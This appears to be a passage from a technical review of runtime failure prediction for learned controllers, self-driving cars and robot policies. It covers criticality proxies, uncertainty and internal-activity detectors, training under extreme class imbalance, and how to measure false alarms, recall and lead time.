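Rare transitions are harder to estimate. If a transition never occurs in the records, plain counting gives it a probability of zero, so Wang and Wei add a small constant to the count of every physically possible transition. With 184 recorded transitions and four possible next states, an unseen transition gets a probability of 0.5 per cent if the constant is 1, and 0.05 per cent if it is 0.1. The estimated probability of the rarest failures can therefore depend more on the constant the engineer chooses than on the records.

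### The controller's ratings of its own actions

A program trained by reinforcement learning rates its possible actions at every step, and these ratings are available without any extra sensor. Grushin and colleagues use them to estimate "true criticality", their term for the expected loss of reward from n random actions.

One way to measure criticality is to replay a simulated game. The computer saves the game at a chosen moment, lets the program play on, and records the reward. It then reloads the saved moment, replaces the next n actions with random ones, returns control to the program and records the reward again. It repeats the random version at least ten times, and continues until there is 95 per cent confidence that the average loss of reward is accurate to within 0.2 points. Each step's reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before, so the computer stops after 459 steps, which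 leaves out about 1 per cent of the discounted total.

This is far too slow for live use, and a real truck cannot reload a saved moment. Grushin and colleagues therefore look for a faster substitute, which they call "proxy criticality", and use the difference between the program's highest and lowest ratings of its possible actions. They tested two training algorithms, A3C and APE-X. A program trained with A3C gives each action a probability, and the proxy is the difference between the logarithms of the largest and the smallest. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 give a proxy of 6.8, while 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.1. A program trained with APE-X predicts the future reward from each action, and the proxy is the highest prediction minus the lowest. In both cases, a large value means that the program rates at least one action much lower than its highest-rated action.

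To test how proxy values relate to the loss from random actions, the study used 1,000 games for each combination of game and algorithm, with one moment taken from each game. Half the moments were chosen at random, and the other half were chosen to cover the range of proxy values, because high values are rare in ordinary play. At each moment, the loss was measured for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

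The relationship is noisy. In Beamrider, a shooting game, a single random action had little effect on the A3C program unless the proxy was above 5, while 16 random actions caused a noticeable loss even at a proxy of 1. Grushin and colleagues therefore don't predict the exact loss. For each proxy value they take the 95th percentile, the loss that only one moment in twenty exceeds, and adjust the curve so that it never falls as the proxy rises. The safety margin follows from these curves:

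safety margin = largest n for which the 95th-percentile loss stays within the tolerance, for n and every smaller number tested

Suppose a user can tolerate a loss of one point. If the 95th-percentile losses at the current proxy value are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5 for one, two, four and eight random actions, the safety margin is four actions. During play, the program only has to look up the current proxy value in a stored table. Building the tables for two games and two algorithms took about a week on one desktop computer.

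Grushin and colleagues built the curves from 800 moments and found them fairly accurate on the other 200. The real loss exceeded the 95th-percentile curve in 0 to 7 per cent of cases, depending on the game, the algorithm and the number of random actions, against a target of 5 per cent. But they also estimated, in a separate calculation they call very rough, that the curves rest on the equivalent of only 35 to 51 moments at any one proxy value, and that the supposed 95 per cent could really be 85.

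In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) had earlier checked whether the margins shrink before the player's ship is destroyed. The table gives the average margin in 100 games of Beamrider, for a tolerance of one point.

| Algorithm | Four steps before | Two steps before | One step before | Average over all play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |
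| APE-X | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |

Four steps before the end, the A3C program's margin was already well below its average, but the APE-X program's was close to normal. On this evidence, the lead time is a few video game steps.

The best-known result is that 47 per cent of the A3C program's losses fell in the lowest 5 per cent of safety margins. Grushin and colleagues infer that a person who supervised only 5 per cent of decisions could potentially prevent almost half of the losses. But the result describes the proxy value just before the ship's destruction, which was among the highest 5 per cent of all values in 47 per cent of cases. For APE-X the share was 22 per cent. Both shares are far above the 5 per cent expected from an uninformative signal, so the proxy contains information about approaching losses. However, an alert at the last step would give a person no time to act, and nobody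 in the experiment tried to intervene. Flagging 5 per cent of decisions would also produce a lot of alerts, with 100 in a game of 2,000 steps.

### Random actions and real mistakes

Safety margins are useful only if random actions are a reasonable stand-in for the mistakes a controller really makes. Grushin and colleagues considered substituting the action that the program rates worst, but decided against it because the ratings may be wrong, and the test would then underestimate the danger. Random actions do not depend on the program's ratings, and anyone can generate them without knowing what kind of fault to expect.

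Random errors partly cancel out. If a controller moves one unit left or right at random for 16 steps, it typically ends up about four units from where it started. If a miscalibrated sensor makes it move left every time, it ends up 16 units away. A margin of 16 random actions could therefore overstate the system's tolerance of a fault that always pushes in the same direction. A random test can also understate the margin, because it includes sequences that a trained driving program is unlikely to produce, such as alternating between full throttle and full braking.

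A more awkward case is a program that fails by doing what it has learned. If the learned action leads to destruction, replacing it with a random one does no harm and may even help, so true criticality is low just when the program most needs supervision. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the proxy will usually still be high, because the program has learned from similar situations in which its choice mattered. The Beamrider results only partly support this argument, since the proxy value at the last step was not in the top 5 per cent for 53 per cent of the A3C program's losses and 78 per cent of the APE-X program's losses.

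Some results also depend on how a program recovers after the disturbance. In Pong, the APE-X program sometimes lost more points after 16 random actions than after 32. The researchers found that random actions could leave the program playing poorly for a short time after it regained control, so that it lost another point.

A developer could make the test more realistic by replacing the random actions with faults from the service record, such as a frozen sensor reading or a command that arrives half a second late. The same replay procedure would then measure how much those faults reduce performance. Without this test, a safety margin is best read as tolerance to random disturbance, and a safety case would need other evidence about the errors the controller tends to make.

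### Uncertainty in a robot's planned actions

Many robot arms now learn by imitation. A neural network, called the policy, receives camera images and produces the next short sequence of movements. Such a policy may have no estimate of future reward, but it contains other signals.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present FIPER, a predictor that combines two signals. One measures how unfamiliar the scene is. To compute it, they train a network on images from successful runs to reproduce the output of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The two outputs differ more on unfamiliar scenes, so the size of the difference serves as a novelty score.

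The other signal measures how uncertain the policy is. At each step, FIPER samples a batch of possible movement sequences from the policy and calculates their entropy, which measures how widely they scatter over different options. A simple measure of spread would be misleading when a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, because it may produce two very different plans that are both good. Entropy is one bit for two equally likely, clear-cut options and three bits for plans scattered evenly over eight.

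FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It sets the thresholds from successful runs alone, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, so nobody has to induce failures to set them. Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object into place, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair.

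On average across five tasks, FIPER flagged 91 per cent of the failed runs and raised no alarm in 65 per cent of the successful ones. The mean of these two shares, called balanced accuracy, is 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. It ranged from 0.66 on the sorting task to 0.96 on the chair task. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the window length and the type of threshold that worked best on the same five tasks. An alternative threshold raised no alarm in 84 per cent of the successful runs but flagged only 72 per cent of the failures.

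The alarm came on average after 30 per cent of the maximum length of a run. A run counts as failed if the robot has not completed the task by the time limit, so an alarm can come long before the official failure but after the robot has dropped the block. Römer and colleagues also tried adding up scores over the entire run so far. This could raise accuracy, but it made detection much slower. They conclude that the method recognised failed runs mainly because those runs last longer.

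An uncertainty score cannot reveal a confident error. If the scene is familiar and the policy confidently chooses the wrong cup, both of FIPER's signals stay low.

### Internal activity of robot policies

A policy's internal activity may carry more information about failure than its output. *SAFE* (2025) applies this idea to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a plot of one such model's internal activity during ten simulated household tasks, failed runs from different tasks clustered in the same region. In one run, the activity moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

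The SAFE detector passes the numbers in the model's final layer to a small network trained on successful and failed runs. One version of the network scores each moment separately and adds up the scores as the run goes on. The other has a memory of earlier moments and produces a score between 0 and 1. For both, training applies the run's single label, success or failure, to every moment of that run.

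The detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one in about 82 per cent of comparisons on tasks it had seen in training, and in 77 to 78 per cent on new tasks, averaged over four combinations of model and simulated test set. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A much simpler method, which measures how far the internal activity lies from recorded examples, reached 81 per cent on familiar tasks and 74 per cent on new ones. Training a detector therefore helped little on familiar tasks and modestly on new ones.

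Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, object to giving every moment of a failed run the same label. A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and fail only when it tries to put it in the bowl, but a detector trained on those labels learns that the good grasp was part of the failure. Their detector also receives one label per run, but they train it to meet two conditions. First, the highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. Second, the detector finds the moment in a failed run when the score rises most sharply, and the average score after that moment must exceed the average before it.

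Park and colleagues compared several detectors on simulated tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy, first for familiar tasks and then for new ones. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 are vision-language-action models. The SAFE column shows results for the version of SAFE that adds up its scores.

| Model and test set | FIPER's entropy score alone | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
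| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.71 |

The entropy score does much worse here than in the study by Römer and colleagues, where it reached 0.74 on its own. The comparison is not entirely fair, because it leaves out FIPER's novelty score, and FIPER was designed for single-task policies and is not trained on failures. Still, the signal was much less useful on a different kind of robot policy. On a real robot arm, Hide-and-Seek scored between 0.91 and 0.97. SAFE scored 0.99 on familiar cube-handling tasks, compared with 0.97 for Hide-and-Seek, but only 0.80 on new ones. In the simulated tests, the thresholds were meant to allow false alarms in 15 to 25 per cent of successful runs, which would be too many for a robot that stops and calls a person each time.

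The same paper also measures warning time. A separate AI model, GPT-5.2, marked when each failure began in videos of the failed runs. For the failures that Hide-and-Seek caught, its alarm came on average 2 to 8 per cent of the run's length before that point. In a 30-second task, that is 0.6 to 2.3 seconds. The SAFE version in the table was late in three of four settings, in one case by 27 per cent of the run. The version with a memory was usually earlier but less accurate.

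The lead time is longer if the critical event is the visible accident that follows, such as a book hitting the floor after it begins to slip. Hide-and-Seek's score peaked 7 to 11 per cent of the run after the marked beginning, and Park and colleagues say that this peak coincides with the most obvious moment of failure, such as the drop. Adding the two averages gives a lead time of very roughly 12 to 15 per cent of the run, or about four seconds in a 30-second task. A robot could easily stop its arm in that time, but it might not be able to save the book.

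Reading internal activity is also fast. Hide-and-Seek took a thousandth of a second per step, while a vision-language model that judged the camera images took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate. This speed also makes it possible to score several movements before acting. Park and colleagues did this with π0, choosing the proposed movement with the lowest failure score, and its success rate rose from 83.4 to 87.4 per cent.

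These detectors need access to the policy's internals, which a company that buys a robot may not have. They also learn to recognise failure at the task, so if a robot knocks over a lamp but still puts the cup in the right place, the run counts as a success and goes into the training data as an example of safe behaviour.

### Comparing the signals

A designer can start from the failures that matter most and ask which signal would reveal each one first. Measured positions and speeds can reveal a pedestrian turning towards the road, but the controller's internal activity may not if it has not detected him. A robot's weakening grip may appear in the policy's internal activity before any visible movement. A fault in high-level planning, like the skipped checkpoints in Tsai and Hariri's experiment, may have no physical sign until the mission is lost, in which case only a simulation of the mission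 would reveal it earlier.

Combining signals can catch more kinds of failure, but the rule for combining them affects both how many failures are caught and how many false alarms are raised. When FIPER required both of its scores to be high, it caught 91 per cent of failures and raised false alarms on 35 per cent of successful runs. When either score was enough, it caught every failure but raised false alarms on 95 per cent of successful runs. A designer who adds a signal to catch failures that the others miss therefore has to count the extra false alarms as well as the extra detections.

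| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Lead time | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measures | Positions and speeds | Seconds or metres | Three seconds at a three-second cut-off, less if someone brakes | Software faults that have not yet changed the motion |
| Simulated futures | The current state and a model of everyone involved | Probability of the event | As long as the simulation stays realistic | Behaviour missing from the simulator |
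| Reachable states | Positions and limits on movement | Yes or no | A few seconds, before the zones cover the whole street | How likely each movement is, and any movement beyond the limits |
| Learned Markov chain | Yes-or-no facts about the current state | Probability of staying safe for the rest of the run | At most 15.84 seconds without false alarms, in driving scenarios | Facts nobody listed |
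| Ratings of actions | The controller's ratings of its options | Number of random actions it can tolerate | A few steps, in a video game | Many of the mistakes that the controller rates as good actions |
| Uncertainty of a robot policy | Camera images and sampled plans | Novelty and entropy scores | Alarm at 30 per cent of the maximum run, with no measured time to the accident | Confident errors in familiar scenes |
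| Internal activity of a robot policy | Numbers from inside the network | Score for task failure | 2 to 8 per cent of the run before the failure begins, for Hide-and-Seek | Harm done during a successful task |

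## Training a predictor when failures are rare

A learned predictor needs examples of failure, whatever signal it uses, and a machine nearly ready for service produces very few. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity. They argue that dangerous moments are so rare, among so many possible combinations of road, weather and behaviour, that most recorded driving contains very little information about them. The problem gets worse as the machine improves, because a safer car produces fewer failures to learn from.

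### Why rare events make training noisy

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates how each sample in a batch would change the network's parameters and averages the results. This average, called the estimated gradient, determines how the parameters change. If one sample in 10,000 is critical and a batch holds 256 samples, about 97% of batches contain no critical sample.

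The safe samples also add noise. Suppose each sample pushes one parameter up or down by 1. All critical samples push it up, while safe samples push it either way at random. In a million samples, the roughly 100 critical ones add up to a push of about 100. The safe ones average out to zero, but their sum in any given million is typically off by about 1,000, ten times the push from the critical samples. Without the safe samples, the sum would be about 100, give or take 10 because the number of critical samples varies.

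Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. With ρ for the share of critical samples, they compare the usual estimate of the gradient with one that sets the contribution of every safe sample to zero:

variance with all samples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with critical samples only

At one critical sample in 10,000, the variance is at least 10,000 times higher. This lower bound doubles when critical samples become half as common. Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential in the rarity because they define rarity as −log₁₀ ρ, where ρ is the share of critical samples.

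The proof assumes that safe samples' contributions cancel out on average, and that the squared size of a contribution does not depend on whether the sample is critical. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold roughly at the start of training, when the parameters are still random, and say that neither has to hold exactly in practice.

The assumption that safe samples cancel out works better for Liu and Feng's example, a program that learns to make surrounding vehicles challenge a car under test, because uneventful driving contains almost nothing for it to learn. A criticality predictor, however, needs safe samples, because if it trained only on critical ones, it could get a perfect score by always warning. Its developer therefore has to decide which safe samples to keep.

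The developer also has to decide what counts as critical. An earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), says that crashes alone may not be enough. Training also needs near misses, so that the network can learn from both outcomes. The early part of a crash recording may contain nothing dangerous, in which case it belongs with the safe data.

### Resampling and reweighting

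Engineers have several standard remedies for lopsided data. Oversampling repeats the critical samples until they are as common as the safe ones, while undersampling discards most of the safe samples. Reweighting keeps all the data but makes each critical sample count for more in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Bai and colleagues say that reweighting in particular often produces many false alarms.

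A short calculation shows why this is likely. If critical samples count w times as much as safe ones, through either repetition or weighting, even a perfectly trained classifier learns odds that are w times too high:

learned odds = w × true odds

To balance a ratio of 10,000 to one, w has to be 10,000. A state with a true probability of 0.001 has odds of 1 to 999, so the learned odds are about 10 to 1 and the classifier outputs 0.91. With a threshold of 0.5, it warns in every state whose true probability exceeds about one in 10,000. Recall rises because few critical states have a probability below that level, but the classifier also warns in many safe states.

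In this ideal case, a developer who knows w can restore the correct probabilities by dividing the odds by w, but this also undoes the gain in recall. A lower threshold could then have achieved everything the weighting did, and the weighting has added no information about failures.

Real data brings further problems. If the training set repeats the same 100 critical samples 10,000 times each, the network can memorise them without learning what they have in common. Undersampling instead loses information about safe situations. Suppose a developer keeps only 100 safe samples, and one safe moment in 1,000 contains a plastic bag blowing across the road. The training set then has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such bag. In service, these bags would appear about ten times as often as critical events, and a classifier trained without one would have seen no example showing that they are harmless.

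According to Liu and Feng, rebalancing and related methods can usually handle data with fewer than about 1,000 common examples for each rare one, but the ratio in safety-critical perception tasks often exceeds a million to one. They base the 1,000-to-one limit on their reading of earlier work on image recognition, so it is a rule of thumb for other kinds of data.

### A method in three stages

Bai and colleagues remove the easy safe states first, so that later models train on a less lopsided mixture. Their first model gives each state X a score r(X). It trains on pairs, each with one critical state X_p and one safe state X_n, and learns to score the critical one higher:

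ranking loss = −E[log σ(r(X_p) − r(X_n))]

Here E is the average over pairs, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If both states get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 if the critical state scores three points higher and rises to 3.05 if it scores three points lower. Every pair contains a critical state, so every training step includes information about failure. Bai and colleagues call this stage unsupervised, a term for learning without labels, but the pairs depend on the labels.

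They then choose a score threshold low enough to keep most critical states, and assign a criticality of zero to the states below it. For the lunar lander, this removed 95.02 per cent of safe states. If the same share applies to the training data, the imbalance drops from 12,600 safe states per critical one to about 630, which is within the range that Liu and Feng consider manageable. For the two-legged walker, it removed only 79.35 per cent, which would reduce the imbalance from 15,600 to about 3,200.

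The next model is a classifier that trains on all the critical states but only on the safe states that the ranking model failed to remove. It has two branches. One draws critical and safe states equally often, to learn what critical states look like. The other draws at random, so it trains on the remaining data in their actual proportions. The classifier mixes the features f_a and f_b from the two branches, using learned weights W_a and W_b:

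z = α W_a f_a + (1 − α) W_b f_b

The loss mixes in the same way, with α between 0 and 1:

loss = α × focal loss (balanced branch) + (1 − α) × cross-entropy (random branch)

Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. Focal loss multiplies this by a factor that shrinks when the sample is easy, commonly (1 − p)². This factor reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.001 for an easy sample with p = 0.9, but only from 2.30 to 1.87 for a hard sample with p = 0.1. Bai and colleagues also scale the classifier's weight vectors for both classes to the same length, so that larger weights alone don't favor one class.

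In the last stage they fine-tune the classifier's final layers with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates the future reward Q that follows from an action in a given state. The reward is 1 when the critical event happens and 0 at every other step, so the expected reward stands in for the probability of the event. Training uses only the recorded runs that ended in a critical event:

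target = reward + γ × max Q(next state, next action)

loss = Σ (target − Q(state, action))², summed over critical runs

The discount γ is usually slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the target is about 0.99 one step before a crash and about 0.90 ten steps before it, so high values spread backwards along the run. A run of 300 steps has 299 safe states and one critical state, a far better balance than in the full data.

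This choice of data can make the predicted probabilities too high. Suppose a state occurs in 1,000 runs and only one of them ends in a crash. The true probability is 0.001, but the fine-tuning data contain only the run that crashed, which pushes the estimate towards the value for a state that always leads to a crash. The formula also pushes the estimate upwards by taking the maximum over possible next actions, which assumes the most dangerous continuation. Both effects may be small, because only the last layers change, but Bai and colleagues do not test calibration. Their output is therefore safer to use for ranking states by danger than as the probability they define.

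### The lander and walker results

The table gives the share of critical states, then the share of safe states, that the models identified correctly. AUC, or "area under the curve", summarizes performance across all thresholds.

| | Lunar lander | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|
| Safe states per critical state in training | 12,600 | 15,600 |
| Ranking model | 99.27% / 95.02% | 87.60% / 79.35% |
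| With the two-branch classifier | 99.13% / 98.41% | 90.12% / 88.72% |
| AUC with the classifier | 0.9612 | 0.6752 |
| After fine-tuning | 99.18% / 99.06% | 93.09% / 91.66% |
| AUC after fine-tuning | 0.9853 | 0.7163 |

For the lander, the later stages cut the share of safe states wrongly flagged from 4.98 to 0.94 per cent, while recall stayed almost the same. Because failures are so rare, false alarms still far outnumber real events.

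The walker's figures are harder to interpret. If the ranking model had permanently discarded 12.4 per cent of the critical states, the later models could not have found 93.09 per cent of them. Bai and colleagues mention two score thresholds for the walker, 4.2 and 6.8, so perhaps the ranking model classified only the states scoring outside that range and left those in between to the classifier. The later percentages may instead cover only the states that reached the later stages.

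The AUC is also ambiguous because the paper plots two kinds of curve without specifying which one the value describes. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows recall against the share of safe states flagged, while a precision-recall curve shows precision against recall. A ROC curve never falls as the share of safe states flagged rises, so if the walker's curve passes through a recall of 0.9309 with 0.0834 of safe states flagged, the area under it must be at least 0.9309 × 0.9166, or 0.85. The reported value is only 0.7163. The lander's 0.9612 is also too low, since the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.98 at that stage. The AUCs must therefore describe either precision-recall curves or only part of the test data, so they are not comparable with ROC areas from other studies.

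Bai and colleagues also compared their method with class-balanced sampling, the original two-branch network and a method that trains the features and the classifier separately. They conclude that these older methods may not be effective at such extreme imbalance, but they present the comparison as curves without giving the scores in the text.

The lander test provides little evidence about lead time. Bai and colleagues define criticality for any horizon, but in this test they label a state critical only if the event happens at that step. A warning a few steps earlier would therefore count as a false alarm. The input also includes whether each leg is touching the ground, so a classifier could do well by recognising the impact as it happens.

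A developer who needs earlier warning could label the last 50 steps before each crash as critical. This would also reduce the imbalance from 12,600 safe states per critical state to about 250. However, the number of independent crashes would stay the same, and the early steps would be harder to recognise as critical.

The walker test seems closer to real prediction. The input describes the walker's own motion and nine pieces of terrain within range of its lidar, a laser distance sensor. A state is critical if the walker falls at the last piece, which it has presumably not yet reached. Having to predict the fall ahead of time may explain the weaker results better than the imbalance does, since the imbalance is only slightly worse than the lander's. Bai and colleagues do not convert the distance to the last piece into seconds.

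### Learning from recorded disengagements

Developers can avoid much of the imbalance by predicting a more frequent event, such as a disengagement. For BMW's predictor, Kuhn used 2,549 disengagements from six months of test drives around Munich and an equal number of randomly chosen successful stretches. The data set is balanced only because it leaves out most of the uneventful driving, so it has the same weakness as undersampling.

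Kuhn cuts each ten-second recording into overlapping three-second samples that start a tenth of a second apart. This produces nearly 180,000 failure samples, but neighbouring samples are almost identical, and all of them come from only 2,549 separate failures.

A large image network usually needs more examples than this, so Kuhn started with ResNet50, which had already learned general visual features from more than a million photographs, and retrained only 10 of its 50 layers. Each input combines four camera frames, taken one second apart, into a single image of what changed between them. During training, he randomly rotated, shifted and cropped the images to add variety. The network for the car's motion has about 20,000 parameters, compared with ResNet50's 25.6 million, because its only inputs are speed, steering angle, two accelerations and angular speed.

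The earlier article, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, reports that the camera and motion networks together predict failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85 per cent accuracy, with false alarms on 20 per cent of safe samples. In his thesis, Kuhn added a third network that uses the car's planned path, which bends more sharply and becomes shorter before disengagements. The table gives each version's accuracy, averaged over the whole recording.

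| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Motion | 78.8% |
| Planned path | 79.6% |
| Camera | 85.1% |
| Motion and camera | 88.2% |
| Planned path and camera | 88.8% |
| All three | 89.1% |

The combination of all three predicted over 86 per cent of failures seven seconds ahead, with false alarms on fewer than 15 per cent of safe samples. The test used 255 failures and 255 successful stretches, so the small differences at the bottom of the table may be due to chance.

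Kuhn's comparisons suggest that recorded failures are worth collecting. He tested two methods that do not learn from failures. One compares the car's steering with that of a second network, and the other measures how much five networks disagree. Their ROC areas were 0.58 and 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5, while the small motion network reached 0.85. However, Kuhn had to rebuild both methods for BMW's data. In its original study, the steering comparison predicted a Tesla's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90 per cent accuracy, so the roads, the car or the rebuilding may account for part of the gap.

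His error analysis also shows that the motion network had learned to associate low speed with failure, so it tended to miss failures at high speed and to flag slow but successful driving. The successful stretches came at random from both city streets and highways, and a network could gain accuracy just by recognising the kind of road. The combined predictor was almost as accurate seven seconds before a disengagement as just before it. This could mean that it detects trouble early or that it recognises difficult places where cars often disengage. A developer could test these explanations by comparing each failure with successful drives through the same junction.

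Human driving can supply labels without any disengagement. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), one network predicts the steering angle and speed that a human driver would choose, and a large enough difference from what the driver did counts as a failure. A second network learns to predict whether such a failure will occur within the next two seconds. Any recorded drive can provide examples, so failures are much easier to collect. But a network that would pass a parked van on a wide road counts as failing if the human driver chose to wait, even though both choices may be safe. According to Liu and Feng, Tesla has proposed a similar comparison in shadow mode to find rare events, but they found no details of it in the literature.

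### Learning from crashes that did not happen

*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in the United States in 2023. SHRP2, a study that recorded ordinary drivers over millions of miles, captured only one to two thousand crashes, most of them minor. Li and colleagues argue that crash predictors must therefore also learn from crashes that could have happened under slightly different circumstances, an approach they call counterfactual learning.

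Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s when an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead. The driver brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second and stops 1.4 metres short. The recording shows no crash, so it would be labelled safe in a conventional data set. In a simulator, an engineer can replay the scene with the same driver braking 0.2 seconds later, and the car hits the obstacle at 4.7 m/s. If the engineer simulates 100 drivers with different reaction times and 20 crash, the engineer can label the original moment 0.2 instead of 0.

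The statistical case for this is strong. A crash rate estimated from K independent crashes has a typical relative error of about 1/√K, which is 50 per cent for four crashes and 5 per cent for 400. Li and colleagues make a related argument using Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. They propose adding near misses to the training data when their crash probability, as estimated by a model, exceeds a threshold. They expect this to provide more informative samples and reduce the variance without more crashes.

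However, the near misses are useful only if their estimated crash probabilities are right. In the example, the label of 0.2 depends on how often the simulated drivers react late. If real drivers are more distracted and 40 in 100 would crash, the label should be 0.4. Li and colleagues warn that physical warning measures are a poor guide to absolute risk, since many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. Selecting new training data by a model's own estimates also leaves out any dangerous situation to which the model wrongly assigns a low probability.

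Simulated failures may also differ from real ones. Drivers in an emergency may brake, swerve or freeze, and Li and colleagues say that even randomly varied driver models do not capture the full range of human error. They also object that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently. If low grip, poor visibility and late braking each occur in 1 per cent of drives, a simulator that treats them as independent produces all three together once in a million drives. But if heavy rain causes both the low grip and the poor visibility, and one driver in ten brakes late in such rain, all three actually occur together once in a thousand drives.

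Li and colleagues want to use real crash rates to guide the simulation and to check its results for statistical realism. That would help, but as they point out, a simulator can match the total number of crashes and still produce the wrong kinds of crash. The real totals are also uncertain, because police reports miss 30 to 40 per cent of minor or non-injury crashes.

Mixing simulated and real data can create another shortcut. If all the crashes come from a simulator and all the safe driving comes from the road, a classifier can score perfectly by recognising simulated images. A developer can reduce this risk by including safe simulated drives, but still needs real failures to test whether the predictor works outside the simulator. If only 100 real failures are available, it may be better to train on simulated crashes and keep the real ones for testing. If the predictor then catches 90 of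 the 100, the standard error of its measured recall is three percentage points.

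## Measuring false alarms, missed events and lead time

An engineer can measure recall using only recorded failures, but the number of false alarms depends on how much uneventful operation occurs between failures. When failures are very rare, a predictor that wrongly flags less than 1 per cent of safe moments can still raise more than a hundred false alarms for every correct warning.

### The base-rate calculation

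The lunar lander classifier that Bai and colleagues built had a recall of 99.18 per cent and raised false alarms in 0.94 per cent of safe states. At the training ratio of 12,600 safe states per critical one, each critical state comes with:

false alarms = 12,600 × 0.0094 = 118.4

correct warnings = 0.9918

precision = 0.9918 / (0.9918 + 118.4) = 0.0083

Precision is about 0.8 per cent, or one correct warning in 120. The two-legged walker has 15,600 safe states for every critical one, and 8.34 per cent of the safe states trigger false alarms. This gives about 1,301 false alarms per critical state and a precision of 0.07 per cent, or one correct warning in 1,400.

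The same calculation in terms of odds separates the quality of the predictor from the rarity of the event:

correct warnings / false alarms = (recall / false-alarm rate) × (critical states / safe states)

For the lander, recall divided by the false-alarm rate is about 106. A warning therefore multiplies the odds of a crash by 106, but the odds before a warning are only 1 to 12,600. For half the warnings to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.94 to 0.008 per cent.

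These results assume that the test data have the same ratio of safe to critical states as the training data, the only data for which Bai and colleagues report it. They do say their method suits test data with more than 10,000 safe states per critical one. At exactly 10,000, the lander's precision would still be only 1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the model achieves high precision as well as high recall.

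The calculation may still make the lander's classifier look worse than it is. Bai and colleagues label only the step of the crash as critical, so if the classifier flagged the 50 steps before each crash, 50 of the 118 false alarms would be early warnings of a real crash. A higher threshold might also help. If the reported area of 0.9853 belongs to a precision-recall curve at this ratio, precision must stay close to 100 per cent over almost the whole curve and fall sharply only at the end. Raising the threshold would then remove nearly all the false alarms at the expense of missing a few more crashes. If the area comes from more balanced data, there may be no such threshold.

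### From percentages to alarms per hour

Drivers and operators experience false alarms per hour, which an engineer can calculate from the percentage of safe moments flagged:

false alarms per hour = decisions per hour × false-alarm rate

The BMW predictor in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* raised false alarms on 20 per cent of safe samples. At one decision every ten seconds, that would be 360 × 0.2 = 72 false alarms an hour, or one every 50 seconds. Kuhn's later version, with a false alarm rate just under 15 per cent, would raise up to 54 an hour. If the car needed one takeover an hour and this later version caught 86 per cent of them, only about one warning in 64 would be correct.

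A monitor that decides every second would nominally give 720 false alarms an hour, but consecutive decisions use almost the same data, so many of these would belong to the same alarm. The engineer needs a rule for merging them, such as counting a new alarm only after several seconds without an alert. A count of alarms also doesn't measure how long they last. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026), which describes a monitor for conflicts between a self-driving car and other road users, reports both the count and the duration. Two versions of the monitor each triggered twice on the same recordings, but one kept its highest alert on for 0.3 per cent of the time and the other for 1.4 per cent.

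The two triggers came from only 5.86 minutes of driving, a rate of 20 an hour. With so few triggers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 74 an hour, so the result cannot distinguish a monitor that triggers fairly rarely from one that triggers as often as BMW's. On eight minutes of motorway driving, which the monitor was not designed for, the version with the longer alerts triggered 60 times, or 450 times an hour. Part of the increase may come from the higher sampling rate of the motorway recordings, which made a trigger easier to reach. A false-alarm rate therefore needs to be reported with the hours of driving, the types of road and the sampling rate.

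### Accuracy, ROC curves and precision-recall curves

By accuracy, a program that never warned would again win, with 99.992 per cent against 99.06 per cent for the lander's classifier.

The area under the ROC curve hides the problem in a different way. It is the probability that a randomly chosen critical moment scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, which stays the same even if safe moments become a thousand times more common. At the lander's ratio of critical to safe moments, precision can exceed 50 per cent only where the false-alarm rate is below 0.008 per cent. On a plot ten centimetres wide, with a horizontal axis running from 0 to 100 per cent, that range is less than a hundredth of a millimetre across. Nearly all of the area therefore comes from thresholds at which most warnings are false.

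A precision-recall curve shows these differences better. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that predict when drivers will take over from driver-assistance software. In one comparison, the area under the ROC curve was 0.843 for a neural network and 0.870 for XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. The areas under their precision-recall curves were much further apart, at 0.429 and 0.608.

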